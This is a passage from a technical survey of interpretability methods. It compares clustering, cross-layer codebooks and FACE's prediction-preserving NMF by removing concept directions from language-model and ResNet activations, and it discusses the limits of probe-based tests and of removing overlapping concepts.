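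Intervening on a cluster tests whether the network uses it, which how well separated the cluster is doesn't show. When Rumbelow intervened on her regions, how cleanly a layer separated two kinds of prompt did not predict how strongly changes at that layer affected the output.

*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* compares agglomerative clustering with other methods on this test. Its own method learns a codebook of 400 vectors, similar to that of Yu and colleagues, but uses the codes from one layer to help rebuild the activations four layers later. The clustering baseline also has 400 clusters. The test has four steps:

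1. Find the word in a text that contributes most to the language model's answer.
2. Look up the codebook vector or cluster centroid for that word.
3. Remove this vector's direction from the activation that represents the whole text.
4. Give the result to a probe, a small separate classifier trained on the original activations, and measure its accuracy.

The table gives the probe's accuracy in percent. Lower values after removal mean a larger effect.

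| Model and task | Nothing removed | Cluster centroid removed | Codebook vector removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 88 | 63 | 6 |
| RoBERTa, toxic comments | 91 | 56 | 61 |
| RoBERTa, news topics | 73 | 39 | 10 |
| BERT, film reviews | 82 | 78 | 53 |
| BERT, toxic comments | 90 | 76 | 74 |
| BERT, news topics | 75 | 67 | 65 |
| Llama, film reviews | 91 | 78 | 79 |
| Llama, toxic comments | 84 | 78 | 79 |
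| Llama, news topics | 89 | 85 | 88 |
| Qwen, film reviews | 87 | 67 | 61 |
| Qwen, toxic comments | 83 | 64 | 58 |
| Qwen, news topics | 89 | 75 | 75 |

Removing a centroid lowered accuracy in all 12 cases, by 4 to 35 points. The cross-layer codebook usually had a larger effect than clustering, but clustering had the larger effect on all three Llama tasks. The comparison also included two sparse autoencoders and a single-layer codebook. Of the five methods, the cross-layer codebook had the largest effect in five cases and clustering in three.

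The 6% accuracy on film reviews needs a different interpretation from the other figures. A review is either positive or negative, so a probe that had lost all the relevant information would still be right about half the time. Reversing this probe's answers would make it 94% accurate, which means the information is still there but with its sign flipped.

A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose the first coordinate is the same for all reviews and the second is 1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones. A positive review lies at (4, 1), and its most important word belongs to a concept with the vector (1, 1). Removing the concept subtracts (2.5, 2.5) and leaves (1.5, −1.5), which a probe that reads the second coordinate would call negative. A negative review at (4, −1) with the concept (1, −1) ends up at (1.5, 1.5), which the probe would call positive. The probe gets both reviews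 wrong even though the second coordinate still separates them, so the fall in accuracy doesn't measure how much information the removal destroyed.

The paper uses two controls. The first removed a random direction, which changed accuracy by less than one point in most cases. This is a weak comparison, because an activation with hundreds of dimensions has only a small part of its length along a random direction. The second, better control removed codebook vectors that belonged to other words. Removing the correct vector reduced accuracy more in eight of nine cases. On film reviews, removing the correct vector reduced RoBERTa's accuracy to 6%, compared with 62% for other words' vectors. On news topics, however, removing other words' vectors reduced its accuracy from 73% to 29%, so much of the effect there isn't specific to the concept. This control also tended to use vectors far from the correct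 one, which made a larger effect from the correct vector more likely, and it didn't test the cluster centroids.

Removing the sparse autoencoders' features, even ten at once, had almost no effect on Llama and Qwen. The features may still matter, because the test removed the directions that the encoder uses to read them. The direction that detects a concept can differ from the one along which the network encodes it, as Doumanoglou and colleagues' paired directions illustrate.

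More importantly, the test measures only the effect on the probe, and never runs the rest of the language model on the changed activation. For Llama and Qwen, the probe's input is an average of the activations over all the text's tokens, which the models themselves don't compute. The results show that clusters contain information about the task and that removing their directions disturbs it, but not that the models use these directions to produce their answers.

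### Making concepts preserve the prediction

Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, use the network's own output, both to find the concepts and to test them. Their method adds a term to non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). With the activations in a table A, the concept vectors in W and the weights in U, it minimises

½‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ KL(h(A) ‖ h(UWᵀ)),

where h is the part of the network after the chosen layer. The first term is the usual reconstruction error. The second compares the class probabilities that the network computes from the original activations with those it computes from the rebuilt ones, and λ sets the balance.

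FACE needs the second term because even a small error in the activations can change the network's answer if the output is sensitive to changes in that direction. CRAFT, another method based on NMF, has no such term. In a test on train photographs that a ResNet-34 had classified correctly, the network was right on only 40% of them when it used CRAFT's reconstructed activations, and on all of them when it used FACE's.

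Bhusal and colleagues then removed 25 concepts cumulatively, starting with the most important, and recorded how quickly the network's accuracy fell. They also started from an empty activation and added the concepts back. Both scores are higher when a few concepts account for most of the accuracy. These are the results for ResNet-34, with ICE as a third NMF method:

| Test and dataset | ICE | CRAFT | FACE |
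|---|---|---|---|
| Removal, ImageNet | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Removal, COCO | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Removal, hair and hats | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Addition, ImageNet | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Addition, COCO | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Addition, hair and hats | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

This is better evidence of use than a probe provides, because the network itself processes the changed activations. But a method can get excellent scores on this test by putting everything into a single concept, such as "whatever makes this a train", which explains nothing. FACE comes close to doing this on COCO, where the Gini index of its importance scores, a measure of how concentrated they are, is 0.947. With 25 concepts, the index is 0.96 if one has all the importance and 0.92 if two share it equally.

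Bhusal and colleagues didn't test whether people can interpret the concepts. In one example, FACE's main concept for grey hair covered facial features, while CRAFT's covered the hair. The network could be relying on facial features as a shortcut, which a more natural-looking explanation would obscure, but confirming this would require changing the faces and the hair separately.

### When an input has several concepts

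None of these experiments shows what happens to the other concepts when one is removed. The codebook test removes one concept per text, and Cluster Paths gives each image one cluster per layer. FACE allows several concepts at once but removes them cumulatively, so it measures the second only after removing the first.

Removing one concept will disturb another unless their vectors are perpendicular. Suppose the vector for dogs is (1, 0), the vector for bicycles is (0.6, 0.8), and a photograph of a bicycle lies at (0.6, 0.8). Removing the dog direction moves the photograph to (0, 0.8), and its score along the bicycle direction falls from 1 to 0.64. If the network then fails to recognise the bicycle, that would not show that it uses the dog concept to recognise bicycles.

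The order of removal matters too. A photograph of a dog and a bicycle lies at (1.6, 0.8). Removing the dog direction and then the bicycle direction leaves (−0.384, 0.288), so the second step brings back part of the dog direction with the opposite sign. Removing both directions together avoids this but also removes any other concept that lies in the same plane.

Soft memberships must sum to one, so lowering one raises others. Suppose an intervention doubles an activation's distance from the dog centroid without changing its distance from the bicycle centroid. In fuzzy c-means with m = 2, a bicycle membership of 0.5 rises to 0.8. Researchers therefore can't tell from memberships alone whether an intervention left the other concepts intact.

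A suitable test would use inputs that clearly show two things, such as a dog and a bicycle, and check the network's output for each. Removing the dog cluster should stop the network from reporting a dog without affecting its answer about the bicycle, and vice versa. Bağcı and colleagues' captioning experiment comes close. It suppressed one object and checked whether the captions still mentioned the others, but it used parts of split units instead of soft or overlapping clusters.
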